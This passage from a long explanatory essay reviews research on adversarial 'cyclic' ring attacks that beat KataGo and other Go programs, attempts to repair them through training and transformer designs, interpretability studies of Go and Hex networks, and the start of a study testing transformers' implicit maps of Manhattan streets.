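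It is even less clear how common such weaknesses are outside Go. Around the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. According to Wang and colleagues, this attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues consider the two results strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. But both teams attacked Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually easy to exploit, so that conclusion may hold only for Go.

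### The dispute over "superhuman"

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman based on a chain of estimates rather than matches against the best players. The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The researchers assumed that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, although 20 straight wins support a rate of only about 83%. They then linked ELF OpenGo to KataGo through games between programs and extrapolated to different amounts of search. The estimated margin over the best human is large enough to allow for some error in these steps, but every step depends on transitivity, which the cyclic attack breaks.

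*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the label "superhuman" because humans have beaten the programs. Its original title called Go "un-solved", which drew the objection that solving a game means working out perfect play, and nobody had ever done that for Go.

A more serious objection in the same discussion is that the human winners were carrying out a strategy that a computer had found through a great deal of computation. The reply was that chess players also prepare with computers. If a player finds a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening that way and wins with it, the player has still beaten Carlsen. Nobody can memorize replies to every possible game, so the player has to understand the computer's discovery as a general idea and apply it to new positions. Pelrine's games fit this description well.

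The critic answered that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, it would be unclear who had really won. The post's defender doubted that such a search would find anything a weak player could use against Carlsen. KataGo's vulnerability to weak players is the most important difference between it and a human champion. A champion may fall for a trap, but it is hard to imagine one losing to a novice with a single plan, let alone repeatedly.

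Part of this difference is because KataGo was frozen. A professional who lost a ring this way would watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. That makes the comparison unfair as a contest of learning ability. The weakness still matters almost as much in practice, because users of a finished program have to rely on the frozen version.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

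Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with a two-stone head start in July 2026 without using the cyclic attack. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards with 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

KataGo won the first game. An unexpected early move upset Shin's preparation, and a small mistake at move 90 forced Shin to try to capture a white group in the centre. The attempt failed, and Shin later lost a large group and resigned.

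In the second game, Shin chose an opening called the Flying Dagger. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that this opening settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Wang and colleagues had listed it among the known weaknesses of Go programs but said developers had since dealt with it. Shin won by 4.5 points after 299 moves.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin stuck to his plan of avoiding fights and holding secure territory, then built a large area from the top of the board to the centre. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) also credits his strategy of avoiding fights. The cyclic attack instead starts a fight over a huge group, and it usually wins by around 100 points or more.

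The scores suggest that KataGo was still the better player in the games it lost. The two stones were worth about 17 or 18 points, so KataGo made up roughly 13 points in the second game and 7 in the third. These figures are rough because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. The time limits also weakened KataGo's play. The match suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many people expected, at least under these conditions, but it does not show that a human can win on equal terms by ordinary play.

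PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and other players had already beaten it with the cyclic attack. Shin is a far stronger player than Pelrine and started with two extra stones, while Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine. They faced different versions of KataGo, however, because its developers had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022.

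## What the Go networks compute instead

The cyclic attack shows that KataGo's network misjudges large rings, but not what it computes instead. The most detailed explanation comes from KataGo's creator, Wu, who suggested in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network counts a group's liberties by a method that works only if the group does not loop back on itself. This would be a failure of learnability, because training would have settled on a simpler method that is nearly always right.

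### Passing counts along a group

Wu compares the network to a game of telephone. A three-by-three layer combines values only from neighbouring points, so a count of distant liberties has to travel along the group over many layers. The easiest method is for each stone to add its own liberties to a running total and pass it to the next stone. If a stone touches one liberty and receives a count of 3 from the east, it passes 4 to the west. Counts travelling east work the same way.

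To see where this goes wrong, number the stones of a chain from west to east and let b(i) be the number of liberties that touch stone i. After t steps, the count that reaches stone i from the west is

F(i, t) = b(i − 1) + F(i − 1, t − 1), with F(i, 0) = 0.

The count from the east, G(i, t), follows the same rule in the other direction, and the stone's estimate for the whole group is b(i) + F(i, t) + G(i, t).

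In an open chain of 12 stones with three liberties, each touching one stone, the counts from both ends reach every stone after 11 steps, and every stone's estimate is 3. More steps change nothing, because no counts arrive from beyond the ends. The rule also works on groups with branches, as long as a stone never sends a count back to the neighbour it came from.

Joining the ends forms a ring of 12 stones around a two-by-two area, again with three liberties. After 12 steps the counts have gone all the way around the ring, and each direction gives 3. After 24 steps each direction gives 6, so the estimate is 12, or 13 for a stone that touches a liberty.

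| Steps | Estimate on the open chain | Estimate on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 or 13 |
| 36 | 3 | 18 or 19 |

Stopping earlier would not solve the problem, because counting an open chain of 12 stones takes 11 steps, and after 11 steps the estimate for the ring is already about twice the true number. If all 80 layers in the blocks of KataGo's 40-block network passed counts in this way, the estimate would reach about 40. But each layer has its own weights, so they do not all have to do so.

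A correct method has to remember which stones and liberties it has already counted. Wu contrasts two definitions of a group's liberties. One is the size of the set of empty points next to the group, and the other is the running sum described above, corrected for empty points that touch the group from several sides. The set is more elegant, but the sum is easier to compute because it needs no memory of earlier points. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places their code has visited, so the code works on trees but fails on loops.

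The simpler method would rarely lose KataGo a game. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, and recalls that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. Wu adds in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that the ring often survives even when the count is wrong. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the network to learn the harder method.

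A ring with only three liberties is too easy an example for KataGo, because its input already marks liberty counts of up to three. Leela Zero's network receives no such marks, and it also misjudges rings.

### Breaking the ring

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. The edits add a crosscut, a two-by-two square with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other. Neither colour connects through a crosscut, so the surrounding stones no longer form a closed ring, but the inner group still cannot get out. KataGo's error disappears in these edited positions, whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lie outside it or between it and the inner group.

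These tests count against a rival explanation in another forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, that KataGo mistakes the inside of the ring for one large eye and overlooks the strong opposing group there. A poster in the thread, apparently Wu, points out that the broken versions enclose the same kind of group but never cause the error. The poster also argues that KataGo should overrate its opponent's rings as much as its own, since the mistake concerns the shape, not its owner.

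One objection, from the post that started Wu's discussion, is that miscounting on rings can't fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replies that this supports the hypothesis, since KataGo handles interior liberties well unless a large ring is present. The reply is convincing about interior liberties, but the tests establish only that closing the ring causes the error. Any method that fails on rings would produce the same results, whether or not it counts liberties twice.

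Wu is more than 70% confident that convolutional layers and scarce data are the main causes, even if the details of the explanation are wrong. Wu says there is no direct evidence yet for double counting. KataGo's judgement of many rings changed sharply within two months of its developers adding a small number of ring positions to its training, which supports the idea that scarce data is a cause. The part of the explanation about convolution now looks weaker, because a Go program built on a vision transformer also lost to the cyclic attack.

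### Why the literal rule is too simple

The network cannot be using the running sum exactly as described, because that sum would fail on some very common shapes. Four stones in a two-by-two square form a loop and, in the open, have eight liberties, two next to each stone. After four steps each direction would give 8, and every stone's estimate would be 18. But a participant in the *Potential rank inflation* thread notes that neither solid clumps of stones nor rings around a single eye cause KataGo any known trouble. Wu's explanation for small rings is that a few layers can recognize them directly and that games contain huge numbers of them. The network must therefore combine any running sum with other rules for small shapes.

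Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which is also hard to explain because counts could not travel across the gap. The network may treat the ring as complete because KataGo could still fill the gap, which it could not do at a crosscut. Nobody seems to have tested this.

KataGo's network also miscounts large groups that don't form rings. About 40% of the way through its training, the attacker was beating KataGo without search, but usually by capturing large groups that were not rings. It surrounded a group that had few liberties, using single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo often responded by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and then lost everything. This attack almost always failed when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. KataGo may therefore have a general difficulty with large groups,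 with rings as an extreme case where the error is large enough to mislead the search too.

Wu points to similar mistakes by Leela Zero, which sometimes failed to recognize that a large group was down to its last liberty. In comments on a study of Leela Zero's network, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes such networks as learning heuristics on top of heuristics, which work almost all of the time. They may not even count literal liberties. Strong players care about how many moves an opponent actually needs to capture a group, which Wu calls fighting liberties. A group with two liberties has three fighting liberties if the opponent must make a connecting move before filling one of them. The number can also depend on which opposing group the group is racing against.

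Miscounting liberties is probably not the only problem, because KataGo often doesn't detect that it is losing until one move before the capture. By then, its input has usually marked the ring as having three liberties, then two. If miscounting were the only problem, these marks should have corrected the mistake several moves earlier.

### Eyes and the two-headed dragon

Miscounting eyes would explain this better. Wu reports that the same misjudgement seems to occur with eyes, and recommends that researchers study them first. If a partial count of eyes travels around a ring and adds to itself, the network may count one eye as two. In its training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always survived, whatever was around them. A group with two real eyes can live with just two liberties, so the marks in the input would be consistent with the mistaken count.

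Wu expects an impossibly large liberty count to have less consistent effects across networks, because a group with no eyes will die despite having many liberties if all the groups surrounding it are permanently safe. This makes the effect harder to study.

In a later interview on the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu describes another rule that fails on rings. A false eye looks like an eye but gives no lasting protection, because the stones around it aren't all connected. The opponent can threaten to capture some of them, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save them. The usual test is whether the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to the eye, in which case the eye is probably false.

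This test gives the wrong answer for a shape called the two-headed dragon. In its simplest form, two curved groups make up a ring and meet at two empty points. Each point looks like a false eye because the groups don't connect there, but both groups border both points. If the opponent plays on one point, both groups still have the other as a liberty, so the stone captures nothing and has no liberties of its own. The opponent can therefore never take either point, and the whole ring is safe. Wu notes that this also surprises people at first, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

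The false-eye rule cannot explain the cyclic attack by itself, because it makes a living ring look dead, whereas KataGo loses to the attack by treating a doomed ring as safe. Networks could easily make both mistakes, since each comes from applying a rule for ordinary groups to a ring. In the interview, Wu says people are still not entirely sure why the networks misjudge these positions.

### The change at layer 26

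Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network by comparing pairs of nearly identical boards. In one pair, from a game KataGo had lost, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best next moves, the number of liberties of any group or which groups would survive. The evaluations of the two boards should therefore have been almost the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. The researchers found the same effect in a position they had constructed by hand.

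They then compared the network's activations on the two boards. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, about two-thirds of the way through the network, two or three channels differed across the whole board. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels differed more faintly when the ring was safe anyway. When the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone, these channels showed no unusual difference, so not every small change to the board produces the effect.

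Training on rings affected the same channels. The researchers ran nine versions of KataGo on one ring position, including two that had trained on such positions. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11. The most recent one then began to differ from the others, and the difference became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, the channels that reacted to breaking the ring had changed the most.

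Several algorithms could produce the difference that the study locates. Because KataGo evaluates the two boards so differently, any channel that helps carry the evaluation must also differ. The channels at layer 26 changed across the whole board, and the sign of the change depended on whose turn it was, as one would expect from a signal about who is winning. They could equally carry an inflated count of liberties or eyes, or indicate that there is a ring. Wang and colleagues warn that these channels may not be the root cause, since large differences between versions appear several layers earlier.

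The effect of retraining is just as ambiguous. The *Potential rank inflation* thread reports that, as KataGo trained on more ring positions, it went through a phase of rating many rings as dead in test positions where they should survive. At that stage it had apparently learned a new heuristic, that rings are weak, rather than a correct count. The changes at layer 26 in the retrained versions might reflect a similar heuristic.

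Researchers could test a more specific prediction of Wu's rule. If two rings have the same number of liberties, the shorter one should get a higher estimate, because the counts go round it more often. After 48 steps, with three liberties each, a ring of 12 stones would get an estimate of 24 or 25, and a ring of 24 stones would get 12 or 13. There is no reason to expect this difference in a channel that only detects rings. If researchers found a count that varies this way, they would still have to show that the network uses it.

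### Stored and used concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* that what a network stores can differ from what a program does. They studied the board game Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Hex has no captures, so the whole game is about connectivity.

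The researchers studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a nine-by-nine board and tested it for nine concepts. One was the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations for 2,500 boards. As a control, they repeated this on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a fixed way. They also built 100 test positions per concept. In the positions for concepts that help a player connect, the agent would lose unless it used the concept correctly. The other concepts concern cells that are not worth filling, so for these the researchers checked whether the agent left the cells empty as it continued playing against itself.

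By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help a player connect. But its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search apparently found the right moves first, and the network picked up the concepts later by learning to predict the moves it chose. So a program with search can behave as if it has a concept that its network barely represents. The agent's play even began to improve before its first layer encoded which cells were next to each other, which this network, unlike a convolutional one, had to learn from scratch.

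Probe results can also be misleading. For two patterns near the edge, the probes did nearly as well on the scrambled boards, probably because these patterns have few possible positions. High accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Bad moves don't always mean that a concept is missing. In Hex, a dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a turn. The trained Hex agent still did so in 25% of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this may be because a wasted move often doesn't change who wins. That explanation doesn't fit KataGo, which loses games by leaving its rings undefended. The Hex study did not alter any activations, so it does not establish whether the agent's moves depended on the information that the probes found.

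### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) altered activations in Leela Zero's network to study how it judges ladders. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain another, and the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. A defending stone on this path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape, so whether to start a ladder can depend on one stone far away. Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo's input already includes the outcome of ladders.

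Du built 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and measured the probability that the network's policy gave to continuing the ladder. It was typically about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the matching boards with a breaker. Replacing a single channel in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect, measured on the logarithm of the probability, which is enough to lower a probability of 40% to about 6%. Replacing the next most important channel produced only 15.7%. Unlike the comparison at layer 26, this experiment shows that the network's choice depends on the channel.

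Even so, the experiment did not reveal the full algorithm. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel barely changed, although the network's preferred moves changed completely. The channel therefore carries information about a possible breaker, and other parts of the network must recognize the ladder. Du also tried to trace how the early layers compute this channel, but the 154 combinations of layer and channel that seemed most important accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

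The network also performed worse on ladders that started out shorter or longer than the two lengths used in the main tests. Du attributes the trouble with longer ladders to their rarity, since players almost never play ladders out in real games. The network uses separate channels for ladders that run in different directions, although the rules of Go treat all directions alike. It seems to have learned several related procedures, each tuned to common cases, instead of one general procedure for ladders.

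As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done the same for rings. Gleave and colleagues planned to investigate how the cyclic attack works, and Du thought a rough explanation would probably not be hard to find. A group working alongside Du looked at a problem related to counting liberties but made little progress.

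## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Trying to repair KataGo could also show why it misjudges rings. If its training games contained too few rings, adding more should help. If convolution causes the errors, a strong program built on a different kind of network should judge rings correctly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with repeated training against new attackers. Every repaired program, at least when using moderate search, lost most of its games to some new attacker, and most of the successful attacks still used rings.

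A repaired program may beat an old attacker only because it has learned the positions that this attacker creates. Tseng and colleagues therefore froze each repaired program and trained a new attacker against it, using the same method as Wang and colleagues. They usually started from an attacker that could already beat an earlier version of the program.

Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that never loses through a mistake an ordinary human player would avoid. For rings, this is a modest standard. In the typical cyclic attack, KataGo could have saved its ring by first capturing the attacker's group inside it, which is easy because that group has few liberties. The researchers say an amateur would get this right practically every time.

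### More rings in the training games

KataGo's developers first changed its training data. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. They added more positions as people playing online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played these games out against itself as usual and learned from the results which rings survive.

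The repair worked against the original attacker, which never beat the network of December 2023. Attackers with further training did much better.

| KataGo network | Attacker's additional training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223, from random weights | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% |

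A GPU-day is one day of computation on one V100, a graphics processor widely used in AI research. Training for both attackers in the last two rows started from the attacker that had already been trained against the May 2023 network.

After the first few months, KataGo did not become harder to beat with rings. The additional training for the last attacker took about 0.7% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then, or 9% including all the attacker's earlier training. The attacker's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because of the cost. But KataGo benefited more from search than it had before the repair. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games and the May 2024 network lost 56%, whereas the unrepaired network had lost 72% even at ten million visits.

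Comparing those two networks best shows the effect of the training data, because they have the same design. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network to its training data. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The network could therefore learn to judge these rings correctly, so its earlier mistakes came from its training, not from a limit on what it could compute.

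But it learned little about other rings. The December attacker had built nearly the same shape inside its rings every time. The next attacker won by making KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring. It also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker that had trained against that network for almost four times as long. The December network was probably already weak to larger rings, but the earlier attacker had not found this weakness.

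Pelrine, the strong amateur who had reproduced the original attack, learned both new versions. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* gives the details. The version with the distinctive inner shape took more than 20 attempts against the December network, which used only 512 visits. In several failed games, KataGo responded to the danger in time. Pelrine finally won by making a threat that also put other valuable stones at risk, so that the decisive move looked like an ordinary capture. The version with the larger ring was easier for a human, and Pelrine won at 4,096 visits after two failures. Pelrine had beaten KataGo at 100,000 visits before the repair, so the repair made the attack harder for people but still possible.

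### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones without getting anything in return.

This gift attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition. Its stricter form, positional superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Suppose one of the attacker's groups is about to die and KataGo has a single stone next to it.

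1. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, which leaves the pair with one liberty.
2. The attacker fills that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo needs to capture the attacker's new stone by playing where its own first stone stood. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.

The attacker can then make a second eye on its next turn, and the group survives. A milder form of the rule forbids repeating a board position only if it is the same player's turn both times. It was KataGo's turn before step 1 and would be the attacker's turn after step 3, so the milder rule allows the recapture.

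In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the attacker two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263 the attacker made an eye at the top of the board, so offering stones again would bring the attacker's group back to life. KataGo did so at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead until it repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366, and it lost by 10.5 points.

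These mistakes are strange because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and giving away the stones would gain it nothing even without those rules. Its input includes the rules in use and marks moves that superko forbids. However, the recapture becomes illegal only after the attacker has taken the stones, so the network has to predict the problem before the input marks it.

Wu, KataGo's creator, found that the network's outputs in these positions did not change when the superko rule changed. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a short summary of the study, Wu suggests that the network has overgeneralized. The version of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games after a different order of moves, and in those cases the rule doesn't matter and the gift is harmless. The network seems to have learned that the shape is always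 safe.

This explanation of the cause is only Wu's best guess. But the unchanged outputs are good evidence that the network does not use the rule here, even though the rule is part of its input. So the same kind of failure can occur without a ring.

The gift attack is also easier to prevent. The sequence takes only two or three moves, so a little more search usually reveals it. Pelrine reproduced it when KataGo played with one visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu, KataGo's developer, added positions from the attack to the training data, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network. Wu also found that older networks misjudge the same positions. The attacker rarely beat those networks, perhaps because it had learned to set up the trap only against the network it trained on.

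### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had included only a small share of ring positions in its training because they did not want to weaken its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share. They started with the unrepaired network of June 2022 and the original attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the attacker until the attacker either won most of its games or used up its training budget. They repeated this nine times.

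KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers play badly in most other respects. It also kept its defences against attackers from earlier rounds because its training data still included games against them.

The ninth attacker nevertheless won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. KataGo had not yet trained against this attacker, so the result alone does not mean that the method had stopped making progress. A better sign of progress would be a steady rise in the computation needed to find a new attack. The attacker's training took 238 GPU-days in the first round, 1,195 in the fourth, 304 in the sixth and 1,005 in the ninth. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers stopped some runs early, while the attackers were still weak. But the ninth attacker beat the programs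 from every earlier round, so the weak attackers had probably missed weaknesses in those programs.

Two further attackers trained only against the final program. One won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which *Iterated adversarial training* describes as passing for its first few moves, won 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The unrepaired network had lost nearly every game at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection. How much is uncertain, because the original attacker had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly began to win against more search, and the two new ones might have done the same with more training.

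The protection also weakened the network's ordinary play, a loss Tseng and colleagues had deliberately accepted. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the unrepaired one won 66% of its games against the repaired one.

The attacker that won 81% started from the early version that did not build rings, but still ended up building them. It first led KataGo to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. This shape is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player connects through the other. The attacker surrounded a ring containing several of these joints and then threatened to cut one. In one game, KataGo responded by connecting three times, and each connection used up one of the ring's liberties. It could instead have captured some of the many attacking stones down to their last liberty. After the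 third connection, the attacker captured the whole ring.

The attackers also varied what they put inside the ring. They used a very large group in the second round and a small one in the fourth to sixth. In the seventh and eighth, the inner group included kos, places where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth attacker used a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who learned to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly be able to beat them all. But the differences were enough for each new version to work against KataGo again.

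### A program without convolution

As far as anyone knew, all the Go programs that had lost to the cyclic attack used convolutional networks. To test whether this was the cause, Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which applies attention to two-by-two squares of the board. They kept the inputs and outputs the same and trained the new network from scratch on games it played against itself.

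They estimate that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it beat Yilun Yang once and split two games with Ryan Li. Its loss came in the Flying Dagger opening, which Shin Jin-seo later used against KataGo. Unlike KataGo, the new program had not trained on hand-made positions from that opening.

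The transformer had the same weakness to rings. The original attacker, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, similar to its result against ELF OpenGo. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. A more cautious conclusion is that a program can have the weakness without convolution. Convolutional networks and transformers could misjudge rings for different reasons. For example, the small transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on random graphs learned shortcuts instead of connectivity. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

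The program was also trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with about 21,700 for the KataGo network of June 2022. The attacker's additional training against it took 409 GPU-days, about 73% as much compute as the program's own training. The attacks on KataGo took a much smaller share. A transformer trained as much as KataGo might be harder to beat.

### Combining convolution with attention

Combining the two designs has given better results, though in a much easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks. For 19-by-19 Go, they compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks. They trained both on the same million games between strong human players.

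The researchers then had the original attacker play each network 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70.44% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. Both networks were trained on the same games, so the difference must come from their design. This suggests that convolution makes rings harder to learn, even if it isn't the only cause of the problem.

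ResTNet was still far from reliable. Both networks also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On rings, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Where the right answer is either −1 or 1, always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong, while ResTNet did no better on average than always predicting 0, though it may have predicted some rings well and others badly.

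More importantly, nobody trained an attacker against ResTNet. The original attacker had learned to exploit KataGo, and its win rate against the vision transformer rose from 2.5% to 78% after further training, even though the transformer used far more search in the later test. The 23.91% figure for ResTNet could rise in the same way. Ju and colleagues also did not test a network of this size on rings after self-play training, which they thought would take too much computation on the full board.

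ResTNet did better on ladders as well as rings. A probe that predicted whether a group would escape was right about 80% of the time for ResTNet and 59% for the convolutional network.

### Which explanation fits the results

A shortage of rings in the training data explains more than convolution does. Whenever KataGo trained on enough positions from an attack, that attack mostly stopped working. But if the shortage were the only problem, the program that went through nine rounds should have been much safer, because nearly a fifth of its new games were against attackers that build rings. It learned to handle those rings but still lost to other rings that a person would find no harder to handle.

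Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause. A program trained only against itself may learn a flawed way of judging groups because its opponent never exploits the flaw. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network was trained on human games and still did badly on rings. Rings are rare in human games too, so the lack of variety may matter more than the source of the games. That network was also small, so general weakness may explain some of its losses.

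The nine rounds exposed KataGo to opponents unlike itself, but only one at a time, and each attacker relied on a narrow plan. Training a program against a large and varied population of opponents from the start would test this explanation better. Tseng and colleagues propose this as future work, along with methods that have produced strong play in the board game Stratego.

Wu puts more weight on how poorly the network generalizes from one kind of fight to another. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some ways that rings differ. The ring may be large or small and have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against a group outside it, and there may be kos or even another ring inside the first. Ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much,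 but self-play produces so many of them that the network learns most kinds. The network does not generalize well enough from these fights to rings, and an attacker needs to find only one kind of ring that it misjudges.

This also explains why more data helps without solving the problem. Tseng and colleagues think much more data might be enough, though this is unclear, because learning to beat a known attacker takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 GPU-days and the attackers' training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If researchers could find new attacks with less compute, they could train a program against many more of them. Whether this would work depends on how many kinds of ring the network has to learn separately. It could work if a few hundred examples cover most of them, but if almost every combination of features needs its own examples,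 attackers will always be able to find combinations that the training missed.

Tseng and colleagues describe the best Go programs as systems that "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their experiments support the comparison with humans better than the claim about representation, because they measured how the programs play rather than what the networks store. A network might detect a ring, as the changes at layer 26 could suggest, and still be unable to judge whether it will survive. The successful repairs against old attackers also show that the networks can learn to judge many rings correctly. They seem to lack a single method that works for rings in general.

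Wu gave a more favourable account of KataGo's progress in the interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026. Go Magic quotes Wu as saying that KataGo now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. The interview may have taken place before 2026, because the interviewer describes the original attack as one or two years old.

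This is compatible with the results of Tseng and colleagues, because a network can judge nearly all known ring positions correctly and still lose most of its games to an attacker that has trained to find the exceptions. The repair may be good enough for someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, but it is not if an opponent can practise against the program beforehand.

### KataGo's transformer networks

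KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training log, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformers, which were stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and self-play began to switch to them. In mid-September the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding them back. A transformer is now the strongest network in the run.

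The analysis service AI Sensei adopted the new networks soon after their release. It says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it gives no figures and does not mention rings. KataGo's log has no record of any tests on rings either, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained an attacker against the new networks.

The result of such an attack is hard to predict from the earlier experiments. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat had trained briefly and without specially prepared ring positions. The new networks come from a much longer run whose data has included such positions since December 2022. If they resist new attackers, the design or the data could be the reason. Researchers could separate the two by giving attackers the same amount of training against KataGo's last convolutional networks, which come from the same run.

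## Maps, language models and image models

Outside board games, the closest parallel to the Go results comes from street maps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always gave legal directions and often found the shortest route, but the streets implied by their directions did not fit together into a possible map.

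### Learning streets from taxi routes

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the compass direction of each move between them. The transformers never received the map.

One training set contained only shortest routes, a second contained routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were legal throughout. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

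Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has a map. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that gives every column the same probability uses no information about the position, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

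### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, exactly the same onward routes are legal. The network accepts an onward route if it gives every move along it a probability above 1%. Let A(s) be the set of onward routes that the network accepts after route s. A network with a correct map must satisfy A(s) = A(t) whenever s and t lead to the same corner and have the same destination.

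The researchers also tested pairs of routes that lead to different corners or have different destinations. Some onward routes are legal after one route but not the other. The last column of the table gives the share of these onward routes that the network accepted where they were legal and rejected where they were not.

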